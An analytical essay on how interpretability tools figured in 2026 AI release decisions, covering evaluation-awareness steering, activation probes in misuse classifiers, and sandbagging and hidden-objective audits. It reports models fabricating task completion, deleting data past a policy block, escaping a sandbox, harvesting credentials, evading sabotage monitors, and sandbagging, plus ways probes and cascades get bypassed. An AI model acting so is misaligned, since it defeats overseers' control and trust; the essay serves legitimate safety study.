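If steering leaves most of a model's awareness of being tested in place, the test will still make the model look better than it is. Anthropic tried to measure how much awareness remained in Opus 4.6 with an activation oracle, a kind of activation verbalizer that answers questions. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript of the blackmail test and counted the model as aware if the oracle's description of any of them mentioned an evaluation. Without steering, the rate of unspoken awareness was very high. Steering nearly eliminated spoken remarks about being tested and substantially reduced unspoken awareness, but the rate of unspoken awareness remained fairly high.

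That counting rule can flag many transcripts by mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that the oracle wrongly mentioned evaluations on 2% of tokens. If the mistakes were independent, it would flag about 64% of transcripts (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) from a model with no awareness of being evaluated. The drop in the share of flagged transcripts under steering is therefore more informative than the share itself, unless steering also affects how often the oracle makes mistakes.

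Checking a tool like this requires runs in which researchers already know whether the model recognised a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to create such runs in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a particular trait so that they can study it. They trained the openly available model Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that print a section sign whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it on edited examples so that it would still print the symbol in its answer but not discuss the symbol or evaluations in its reasoning.

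The symbol gave the researchers a label for each run. They tried to predict the label from activations recorded before the symbol appeared, using ten probes, activation oracles and 22 versions of the Jacobian Lens, a method that translates activations into words. They built all of these on the original model, so none could have learned what the symbol meant. None recovered the label reliably, and the methods did not consistently beat chance.

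Donnelly and colleagues consider this an easy setting in several respects because their model relies on obvious cues. However, those cues are quite unlike a staged blackmail plot. When a prompt told the model that it belonged to the fictional family, it printed the symbol in 99.7% of runs on a standard multiple-choice exam but in only 0.2% on agentic misalignment scenarios. The detectors may therefore have failed mainly at spotting when the model recognized exam questions. The extra training may also have moved the signal to where detectors built on the original model would miss it.

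The study weakens claims about individual transcripts more than it weakens steered tests, which depend only on a shift in the model's average behaviour. But it also weakens the main way of checking whether steering has removed the model's awareness of being tested. Counting the model's remarks about being evaluated is no better, because it would have led a developer to think the problem was shrinking between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Donnelly and colleagues cite AISI's finding that Opus 4.6 mentioned evaluations spontaneously in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. When AISI asked the models after the interaction, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

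### How much interpretability this took

Neel Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his Google DeepMind team's change of strategy, cites the Sonnet 4.5 study as an example of interpretability having real impact. He also points out that the researchers used a simple tool, subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another. In his view, the field's long effort to almost completely reverse-engineer models contributed essentially nothing to it.

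The doubts about SAEs are mostly justified. SAE features did help in the Sonnet 4.5 study, where suppressing "fake or suspicious content" was among the most effective interventions in the automated audits. By Opus 4.6, though, Anthropic had dropped them from this experiment, and a single pair of sentences produced most of the effect. Nanda says his team found SAEs good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew which concept they wanted. Here the concept was easy to guess, because the model kept writing that somebody was testing it.

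Nanda overstates how well the tool worked. He says Anthropic seemed able to stop Sonnet 4.5 from thinking it was being evaluated, so that the company could go back to using its misalignment tests. But the Opus 4.6 measurements suggest that the same kind of steering leaves a good deal of evaluation awareness, and Anthropic did not go back to relying on the agentic misalignment tests.

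## Has it ever delayed, narrowed or stopped a release?

Interpretability research has not delayed, narrowed or stopped a release in any case where Anthropic or OpenAI has given its reasons. In 2026 the two companies withheld one model from the general public, released others in restricted versions, shelved a planned release, and paused or postponed training. They attributed these decisions to the models' capabilities or behaviour, or to precaution. Interpretability researchers helped run one check that could have kept a model from Anthropic's own staff, but the team recommended going ahead, and the model's worst behaviour came to light afterwards.

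### Where evidence from inside a model can enter

Anthropic decides on releases under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules about catastrophic risks. Staff test several versions of a model during training, then judge whether the release candidate crosses certain thresholds, such as being able to help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic can still release a model that crosses a threshold if the matching safeguards are already in place. None of this requires access to the model's internal activations, since staff find out what a model can do mostly by giving it tasks.

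Findings from inside a model matter more for the risk that the model is misaligned, meaning it acts against its developer's intentions. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic claims that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. It bases this on its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, on the particular training it used, and on its alignment assessment. That assessment combines white-box analysis with simulated conversations, reports from staff and outside testing. A clear sign of hidden hostile goals would presumably stop a release, but a milder finding would be weighed against a lot of other evidence.

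OpenAI has a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards even for internal use once a model is dangerous enough. The company tightened its controls after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it widely, followed by a period of restricted use. A monitor also checks everything the model writes and does with its tools, and alerts people who can stop the work. This process relies on the model's behaviour and on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

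### The 24-hour review

Early in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs of unusually strong abilities. It worried that a misaligned model working through tools such as Claude Code, its programming assistant, could do damage from inside the company's systems. For the first time, it held a model back from its own staff for a 24-hour review. Until then, employees could use a new version as soon as tests run during training suggested it was ready.

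During the 24 hours, only a small group could use the model. Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They checked whether the model could evade safeguards, whether it deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities, and how much it could work out without writing its reasoning. They replayed a week of employees' programming requests and monitored the results. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own parameters or the company's main cryptographic keys. The team combined the results into one recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the block.

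Of the assessments Anthropic lists, only the steered version of the automated audit clearly needed the model's activations. Anthropic's summary of the review gives no separate result for that version.

The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The model had refused to help steal parameters or keys, even under pressure. It was better than its predecessor at carrying out covert side tasks without a monitor flagging them. It also sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had not, or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs. Employees got access on 24 February.

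Anthropic later admitted that the review had missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only once employees were using the model under monitoring. Early versions searched the computer's memory for login credentials. One posted an employee's internal material on a public page. When a researcher asked another to stop one evaluation job, it shut down every colleague's jobs. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sealed-off computer and message a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving earlier versions.

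The company says the failure happened because the auditor struggles to fake very long working sessions, the worst behaviour is rare, a small group of testers can't reproduce the variety of real use, and a 24-hour limit pushed staff to look for blatant failures. Steering doesn't solve any of these problems. It may change how a model responds to a scenario, but it can't reveal behaviour that would appear only in a longer or more realistic one.

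Researchers examined activations after some of the incidents and found that features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active when early versions of the model broke a rule and hid it. Anthropic took this as evidence that the model knew it was being deceptive, even where its text was ambiguous. But the company knew about these episodes before examining the activations. It says it adjusted the model's training several times with the behaviour in mind, and doesn't attribute any of the changes to the features.

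The steered audit was part of the evidence behind the recommendation, so it counts as having been used in the decision to open the model to employees. It was almost certainly not decisive, since the other assessments had given the team no reason to stop. The 24-hour delay was a response to the model's expected abilities, not to anything researchers had found in its activations.

### Why the public didn't get Mythos Preview

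In April 2026 Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws, so Anthropic gave access to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to restrict the release.

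The alignment evidence favoured a wider release. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by essentially every measure, though it warned partners that the model's rare reckless actions could do serious damage. White-box analysis suggested that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Anthropic considered this low enough, together with its other evidence, to give it a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's behaviour in unusual situations. But it had not applied the method to any earlier model, so it had no baseline. Anthropic had already decided to restrict the release for other reasons, so a much higher figure would only have added to the case for doing so.

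Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has included the delay to Mythos in a list of choices that he says show the company makes sacrifices for safety. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these choices were costly but thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them.

Anthropic has since released some models in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, is available to everyone and has safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards in those fields, and Anthropic gives direct access only to vetted users. The company bases the difference on the model's abilities. Interpretability may have contributed indirectly, if any of the safeguards use the model's activations.

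Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk during the summer, from very low in the Opus 5 system card of 24 July to low in the August risk report and in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It said it had become less certain after disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. It had published the first of those disclosures on 30 July. The change was therefore based on evidence of what models had done, and it didn't stop Anthropic from releasing Fable 5.1 or, later in September, Opus 5.5.

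### What Anthropic found inside Opus 5

The Opus 5 card reports a white-box finding without tying it to any action. Anthropic ran a natural language autoencoder over transcripts and gave its descriptions to a Claude-based investigator, which looked for places where the activations seemed to conflict with the model's stated reasoning or to contain more than the model had expressed. Claude then grouped the results into themes, and people reviewed them.

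In one episode, the model was auditing expenses and noticed that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. It wrote that it would include both and note the overlap. The autoencoder's descriptions at that point included the thought that "the grader likely won't care", although the task never mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without the note. In another episode, a policy block stopped the model from deleting rows from a live database, and it used a workaround to delete them without asking permission. The descriptions just before the deletion suggested that it believed the user had already approved, but the user had not.

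If accurate, the descriptions would help a developer decide what to fix. A model that fabricates permission needs different training from one that detects it has none and goes ahead anyway. But Anthropic mentions no fix in its account, and the set-up made the analysis an unlikely basis for a release decision. The investigator mostly read transcripts that behavioural monitors had already flagged, so it was better placed to explain known problems than to find problems in transcripts that looked clean. The activations also came from an early version of the model, not the one Anthropic released.

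In that part of the card, Anthropic describes only one tool, the natural language autoencoder. Anthropic doesn't mention its July 2026 research on verbalizable representations, the internal representations that a model can put into words.

### A model whose reasoning became harder to read

The need for white-box evidence was most obvious for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI relies heavily on chains of thought to detect misbehaviour, and Astra's were less informative than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one experiment, researchers gave the models arbitrary rules for their reasoning, such as writing it entirely in lower case. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. A model that can control its reasoning in this way may also be able to keep evidence of misbehaviour out of it. When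 researchers told Astra to carry out sabotage tasks and hide them, it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors.

OpenAI released Astra anyway. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) argues that Astra is better aligned than Sol and less likely to violate security and safety restrictions. The evidence includes a simulation in which both models continued 54,218 real programming tasks from OpenAI employees. A monitor flagged Astra for serious misalignment 34 times and Sol 73 times.

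OpenAI says it identified misalignment in this simulation by judging the model's chain of thought, so some of the drop in flags could come from Astra revealing less in its reasoning rather than behaving better. This probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because OpenAI also found that monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better on Astra than on Sol.

Mentions of being tested also appeared more often in Astra's reasoning than in Sol's. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That comparison can't rule out that Astra suspected a test without writing it down. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for three days, concluded that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

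Anthropic designed its steered tests for this problem, though they are imperfect. OpenAI acknowledges the gap and says its results show the importance of "developing alignment auditing techniques beyond examining the model's chain of thought". It says it is investigating activation monitoring as one alternative. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, described Astra as a model that researchers "can't understand or confidently control". The claim about control is too strong, because in OpenAI's sabotage test almost nothing got past a sensitive monitor that could see both the reasoning and the actions. The claim about understanding is fair to the extent that OpenAI based its case for release on what Astra did and wrote, not on an explanation of how it worked.

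### The shelved model and the training pauses

OpenAI dropped the October launch it had planned for Astra's successor after internal tests, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it was allowed to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done.

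NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had improved in other ways, such as giving up less often on hard tasks. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and train it further.

All the reasons in these accounts concern behaviour that testers could observe by comparing what the model did with what it reported. OpenAI's researchers may also have looked at activations, but the stated failures were enough to explain the decision. Interpretability could still help researchers find out why further training made the model less honest, which might help them avoid repeating the mistake.

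The training pauses also followed visible events. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new safeguards. Later in September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after an agent got past the company's internet restrictions and used a public chatbot. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI responded with stricter engineering rules and monitoring software meant to flag unusual behaviour within 15 minutes.

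Anthropic's delay was different because the company said no safety or security incident had caused it. According to HuffPost Greece's article *Anthropic*, the company postponed pretraining of its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei called this a precaution and denied that any well-founded concern had prompted it. Anthropic wanted time to better protect its models' parameters and raise its alignment standards, and it moved dozens of employees from model development to security, monitoring and safeguards. It may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

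Better interpretability tools could be part of those alignment standards, though the reported plans don't mention them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes recent cases of Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. Anthropic judged these cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September.

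### Grading the decisions

Each grade covers only the decision in its row.

| Decision in 2026 | Stated basis | Finding from inside the model | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic opens Mythos Preview to employees (February) | 24-hour review of about a dozen assessments | Audit with signals of being tested suppressed | Used |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview to partners (April) | Ability to find and exploit software flaws | Features for concealment; private thoughts about being tested | Reported |
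| Anthropic releases Opus 5 (July) | Capability thresholds, safeguards and alignment tests | Unstated reasoning about graders and user approval | Reported |
| Anthropic releases one model as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September) | Abilities in biology and cybersecurity | None cited | No grade |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra (September) | Behavioural tests, written reasoning and safeguards | None cited | No grade |
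| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Deception and exceeding its authorisation | None cited | No grade |
| OpenAI pauses training (September) | An agent got past internet restrictions | None cited | No grade |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining (to January 2027) | Precaution | None cited | No grade |

Outsiders can't tell how close any of the reported findings came to changing a decision, because the companies rarely say in advance what result would do so. Ordinary tests have this problem too. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of a later system card, thezvi complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data on biological risk and then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, without making clear what score would have crossed it. The blogger still thinks most of the resulting decisions are good.

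White-box findings are even harder to compare with a threshold, because they often consist of feature labels and short descriptions with no agreed scale. Anthropic says it will repeat its review for future models before using them internally. If it stated in advance which results from the steered audit would stop it from letting staff use a model, outsiders could check whether interpretability had changed the decision.

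## Which safeguards in live products read a model's activations?

Google and Anthropic have built probes into the safeguards around their language models. The probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons by reading activations the model has already computed. Anthropic designed its probe to screen every exchange, so this may be the most routine use of a model's internals. People in the field disagree about whether these probes count as interpretability.

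Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around the training. Many developers therefore add a classifier, often a second language model, that reads conversations and blocks the dangerous ones. This is expensive, and Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a classifier as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of running the service.

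A probe needs much less computation than a separate classifier, because it reads activations the model already computes to produce an answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the two using Google's open Gemma models. A linear probe that reads all 46 layers of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

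### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to detect prompts asking Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, for help with cyberattacks. This is hard because requests to attack a system can look almost the same as requests to defend one, and both look like ordinary programming. The researchers scored each classifier on a weighted average of its errors, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. Attacks are rare, so even with a low rate of false alarms, most flagged users would be innocent.

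The probes read activations from a layer halfway through the model. Their training set had only 3,175 prompts, all fairly short. The simplest design, a linear probe, scores each token and averages the scores over the whole prompt. An attention probe also averages, but it learns which tokens to weight more heavily. Both designs failed on long prompts, where an attack may be a tiny part of the text and the harmless remainder lowers the average.

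One remedy is to use the highest score instead of the average. The researchers' MultiMax probe does this and missed almost none of the long attacks, but it also flagged nearly 8% of ordinary long prompts, because a few tokens out of several hundred thousand will score high by chance. As a compromise, the probe they chose for further tests averages the scores within every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest of those averages, so a passage has to score high for several tokens in a row.

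| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe (ten-token runs) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

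Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations for so much text do not fit in the training hardware's memory.

The last row of the table shows the alternative to probes, which is prompting a language model to judge each request. The researchers tested three Gemini models this way. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the largest, had a weighted error of 2.21%, and the small Flash Lite had 3.71%. Kramár and colleagues claim at one point that a probe beat all the language models, but in their results Flash and Pro had slightly lower error than every probe. The probes still did nearly as well at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

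Combining the two kinds of classifier in a cascade improved the results again. The probe decides the clear cases at either end of its scale and passes the uncertain ones to Flash. A cascade costing about a fiftieth as much as Flash had a lower error than Flash alone. The best version sent Flash 8% of prompts according to one passage of the paper and about 3% according to another. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so it is safer to conclude that the cascade matched Flash than that it beat Flash.

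Kramár and colleagues report that these findings "directly informed" Google DeepMind's deployment of probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. They do not say which probe design was deployed or in which products, but their account is enough to count the findings as used.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic began with classifiers that read only text. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier for prompts and another for answers, using examples that a language model had generated from written rules. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but they added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of conversations in a sample of 5,000 from the Claude app.

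The replacement that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe has two stages. A linear probe reads activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes its answer. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, reads both sides of the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%.

Google's probes judge only prompts, but Anthropic's has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it. This complicated training because the label on each example applies to the whole exchange. An answer that ends with instructions for a weapon may begin with a harmless paragraph, and ordinary training would teach the probe to flag that paragraph too. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and changed the training so that the passages it scored as most suspicious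 counted the most. The probe could then score the opening as harmless without penalty. Like Google's researchers, they found that a probe should respond to a sustained signal and ignore a single spike.

The researchers ran the system on real Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. They call this a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system runs on live traffic without acting on its verdicts. But they also write in the paper that the system "is used to guard" Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic calls the trial a month of deployment. Most likely, the system went live, but the published refusal rate comes from a trial that may not have refused any queries.

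### What the probe saves

The published figures are detailed enough to work out what the probe contributed. If *c*₁ is the cost of the first check, *c*₂ the cost of the second and *f* the fraction of traffic that reaches the second, the average cost per exchange is

*c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues had also built a cascade without a probe. Its first stage was a small language model that used about a third as much compute as the second stage and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, that cascade used 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units on average. With the probe, the first stage uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the average is about 0.055 units. That is about an eighth as much, which agrees with the eightfold saving the researchers report.

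The researchers also found that the text-only cascade cost 27.8% as much as the original system, and the version with a probe cost 3.5% as much. If the original added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, a developer spending $1 million on answering users would have paid another $237,000 for the original safeguard, $66,000 for the text-only cascade or $8,300 for the version with a probe. These amounts are rough because the researchers measured the percentages on different models, but the amount for the probe version is close to Anthropic's estimate of about 1% extra for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

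The fall in refusals owes less to the probe. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but in Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' comparison, the text-only cascade refused 0.036% of production traffic, less than the version with a probe.

The evidence on security is also weaker than it looks. Attackers paid by Anthropic made about 198,000 attempts on the version with a probe over some 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability, the lowest rate for any system tested. But attackers found 5 in 569,000 attempts on the text-only cascade, and at that rate 198,000 attempts would have produced between one and two. A better reason to think the probe helps comes from a test on about 7,000 recorded attacks, where the probe and the text classifier tended to make different mistakes and together let through fewer attacks than either one alone.

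### Other products

Anthropic extended the method to cyberattacks in February 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities, but raises cybersecurity risks* reports that the company was deploying probes alongside Claude Opus 4.6 to flag misuse in real time and expanding its ability to block traffic. *Offensive AI Is Here* (2026), a post from the security firm Blueinfy, describes the probes as working on activations.

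It is harder to tell whether the safeguards on later models read activations. Anthropic designed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1 to block the same risky exchanges as those on Fable 5. A text classifier could do that as well as a probe could, so the blocking alone is not evidence of a probe.

OpenAI also uses a two-stage system. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues quote its 2025 description of the first stage as a fast classifier that determines whether content is related to biology. That suggests the classifier reads text rather than activations, although it does not rule out probes elsewhere in OpenAI's products. OpenAI was still only investigating activation monitoring for misaligned behaviour when it released GPT-6 Astra. Google and Anthropic therefore remain the best-documented cases, apart from the probes that interpretability companies sell to business customers.

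### How the probes fail

Anthropic argues that probes are hard to fool because an attacker can manipulate what a model writes more easily than what it represents internally. In an earlier paper, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), its researchers Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that probes might prove weaker than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because a probe is part of the model the attacker is trying to manipulate. They had tested probes only against attacks aimed at other systems. The later red-teaming partly addresses this concern for the combined system, but not for a probe working alone.

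Google's results are less encouraging. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten to disguise them, and 26% of attacks that built up over several turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of the disguised attacks. Every classifier in the study, including the language models, let through at least 1% of a set of publicly known jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

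An attacker can get past a cascade by making a harmful request look harmless to the first stage, because the request then never reaches the stronger classifier. Anthropic's researchers deal with this by setting the probe's threshold low enough that it sends far more traffic to the second stage than the system eventually refuses. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. Biologists may therefore notice it more than other users, though the second stage should clear many of those flags.

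### Why Google's researchers chose plain probes over sparse autoencoders

The probes in these products are close to the simplest white-box tool available. A more ambitious design would run the activations through an SAE and build a detector from a few of its features, so people could see which concepts triggered an alarm. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a comparison of the two approaches.

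They tested which method better detected harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open model. The training data contained harmful and harmless requests, including some disguised with jailbreak text and some that only looked harmful, such as an instruction to count the words in a dangerous question. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from different sources, with disguises that were not in the training data. The team expected SAEs to have an advantage here because a detector limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

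The plain linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used one SAE feature could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 features handled familiar prompts well but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Retraining the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than the plain probe, which suggests that the SAE lost information the task needed.

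The SAEs helped in one way, by exposing accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, which the team then removed. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could identify such patterns about as well.

Smith and colleagues gave basic SAE research a lower priority and turned to comparing versions of a model, studying models trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering. The team later made a wider change of strategy. They said the probing result alone would not have been enough, but other groups had reported similarly disappointing results when using SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them. This is a clear case of an interpretability finding changing what people did, but it fails Orgad and colleagues' test of actionability because the decision was about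 interpretability research.

Sam Marks, a researcher who had used SAEs to audit models, argued in the post's discussion that the test was unfair. He said that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not yield a better classifier, because nothing guarantees that a detector restricted to a few concepts will generalise better. A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that a gap this large suggests the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Marks is probably right that the experiment shows little about whether SAEs are good for understanding models, but it gave companies choosing a filter a clear reason not to use one based on SAEs.

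### Do probes count as interpretability?

Alain and Bengio introduced probes in 2016 to find out which information a simple classifier could read from each layer of a trained network. An engineer can use a probe to block requests without learning anything about the model from it.

For that reason, Marks would not count such a probe as interpretability. He thinks researchers should treat a probe as a baseline from outside the field if they use it only as a classifier and do nothing with the direction it finds. But he accepts that a probe is arguably an interpretability technique when researchers use it to discover accidental patterns in a dataset. Anthropic takes a broader view and says that its probes build on its interpretability research. Kramár and colleagues list interpretability among their paper's keywords.

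The way the engineers built these probes supports Marks's view. They trained the probes on labelled examples, like any other classifier, and improved them by adjusting the training and the way the scores combine. Google's researchers also used AlphaEvolve to design probes. In this system, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and the best versions are kept. It tried about 2,500 designs and found by itself the method of taking the highest score. Its best probe had a weighted error of 2.53%, about the same as the researchers' own, and nobody had to explain how Gemini represents a cyberattack for the search to work.

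Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tried retraining a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier. It caught jailbreaks slightly better than a separate language model that cost a quarter as much to run as the original. It also did better than their probes, though the probes cost less to run. Few people would call retraining a layer interpretability, but like a probe, it saves money by reusing the model's computation.

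The argument for giving interpretability research some credit rests mostly on the people involved. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well linear probes worked, and predicted in a post that developers could use them for monitoring that takes little compute. Ten months later, four of the eight researchers were among those who reported on the Gemini probes. Google might well have adopted probes without them, since Anthropic had published its own results in 2025, but their experience with activations probably made the work faster.

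Anthropic already had text classifiers that screened for weapons requests, so the probes did not determine whether it would do so. The probes probably did make it possible to screen with about 1% of the compute needed to run the model, since the lightest text-only design its researchers tested needed eight times as much. This saving is good evidence that access to a model's activations is valuable. It is much weaker evidence for the interpretability field's larger claim that understanding a model makes it safer, because the probes would work just as well if nobody studied what they had learned.

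## Do auditors find more when they can look inside the model?

When researchers plant a fault in a model and ask auditors to find it, tools that read its activations occasionally beat ordinary conversation, but unusual ways of prompting or retraining the model have mostly worked better. Outside evaluators of commercial models began to get deeper access only in late 2026, and none seems to have published a conclusion that depends on a model's activations.

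### A blind test for auditors

When an auditor finds nothing wrong with a commercial model, nobody knows whether the model is sound or the auditor missed a fault. A blind auditing experiment removes that doubt, because one team trains a model to have a hidden goal and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of reward hacking and trained it to conceal this under questioning. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026).

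So people can find a hidden goal, at least one that somebody planted. But with only four teams, skill or luck could explain the one failure as easily as a difference in tools. And nobody can rerun the game with the same people once they know the answer.

In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh every time. Their agent could chat with Marks's model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. It solved the game in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and it tended to fixate on its early guesses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%, even though the agents had no better view of the model's internals.

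### Models that hide their abilities

AISI and the research group FAR.AI ran a harder auditing game about sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test. A model that sandbags could reach the public with too few safeguards.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models. Two of them underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were honest. The red team could also give any model odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to make honest models look suspicious. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and run deception probes on the models' activations.

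The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers, missed the other and wrongly accused all three honest models. Much of the trouble came from relying on transcripts and prompting. The red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like those of a model that didn't know the right ones. The deception probes did better than transcripts and prompting, and correctly pointed to one sandbagger across many tests. But the planted double negatives also triggered the probes, and the blue team had trouble checking whether a high score was evidence of deception.

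In the next phase, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct answers from a stronger model. Training on a single correct answer restored a sandbagger's full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The team got two of the five models right in the end, which is still worse than guessing.

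Retraining a model requires more access than a chat window provides, but it doesn't require interpreting activations. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use retraining for now to remove possible sandbagging, even if they haven't detected any. That is probably good advice for a developer who mainly wants to know what a model can do, although sandbagging triggered by a password is artificial and may be easier to remove than a strategy the model developed by itself.

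After the game, the researchers tried SAEs and other probes on the same models. These showed some promise, but by then everyone knew the answers, and the researchers did not find strong evidence that the blue team would have won using these methods. They also caution that ten models and one blue team are too few to reliably estimate how often any method works.

### White-box and black-box tools side by side

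A language model can play the auditor thousands of times, so researchers can compare many tools. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep three kinds of secret: a word the model hints at but never states, an instruction in encoded text, and the user's gender. A smaller model then tried to guess each secret using different tools.

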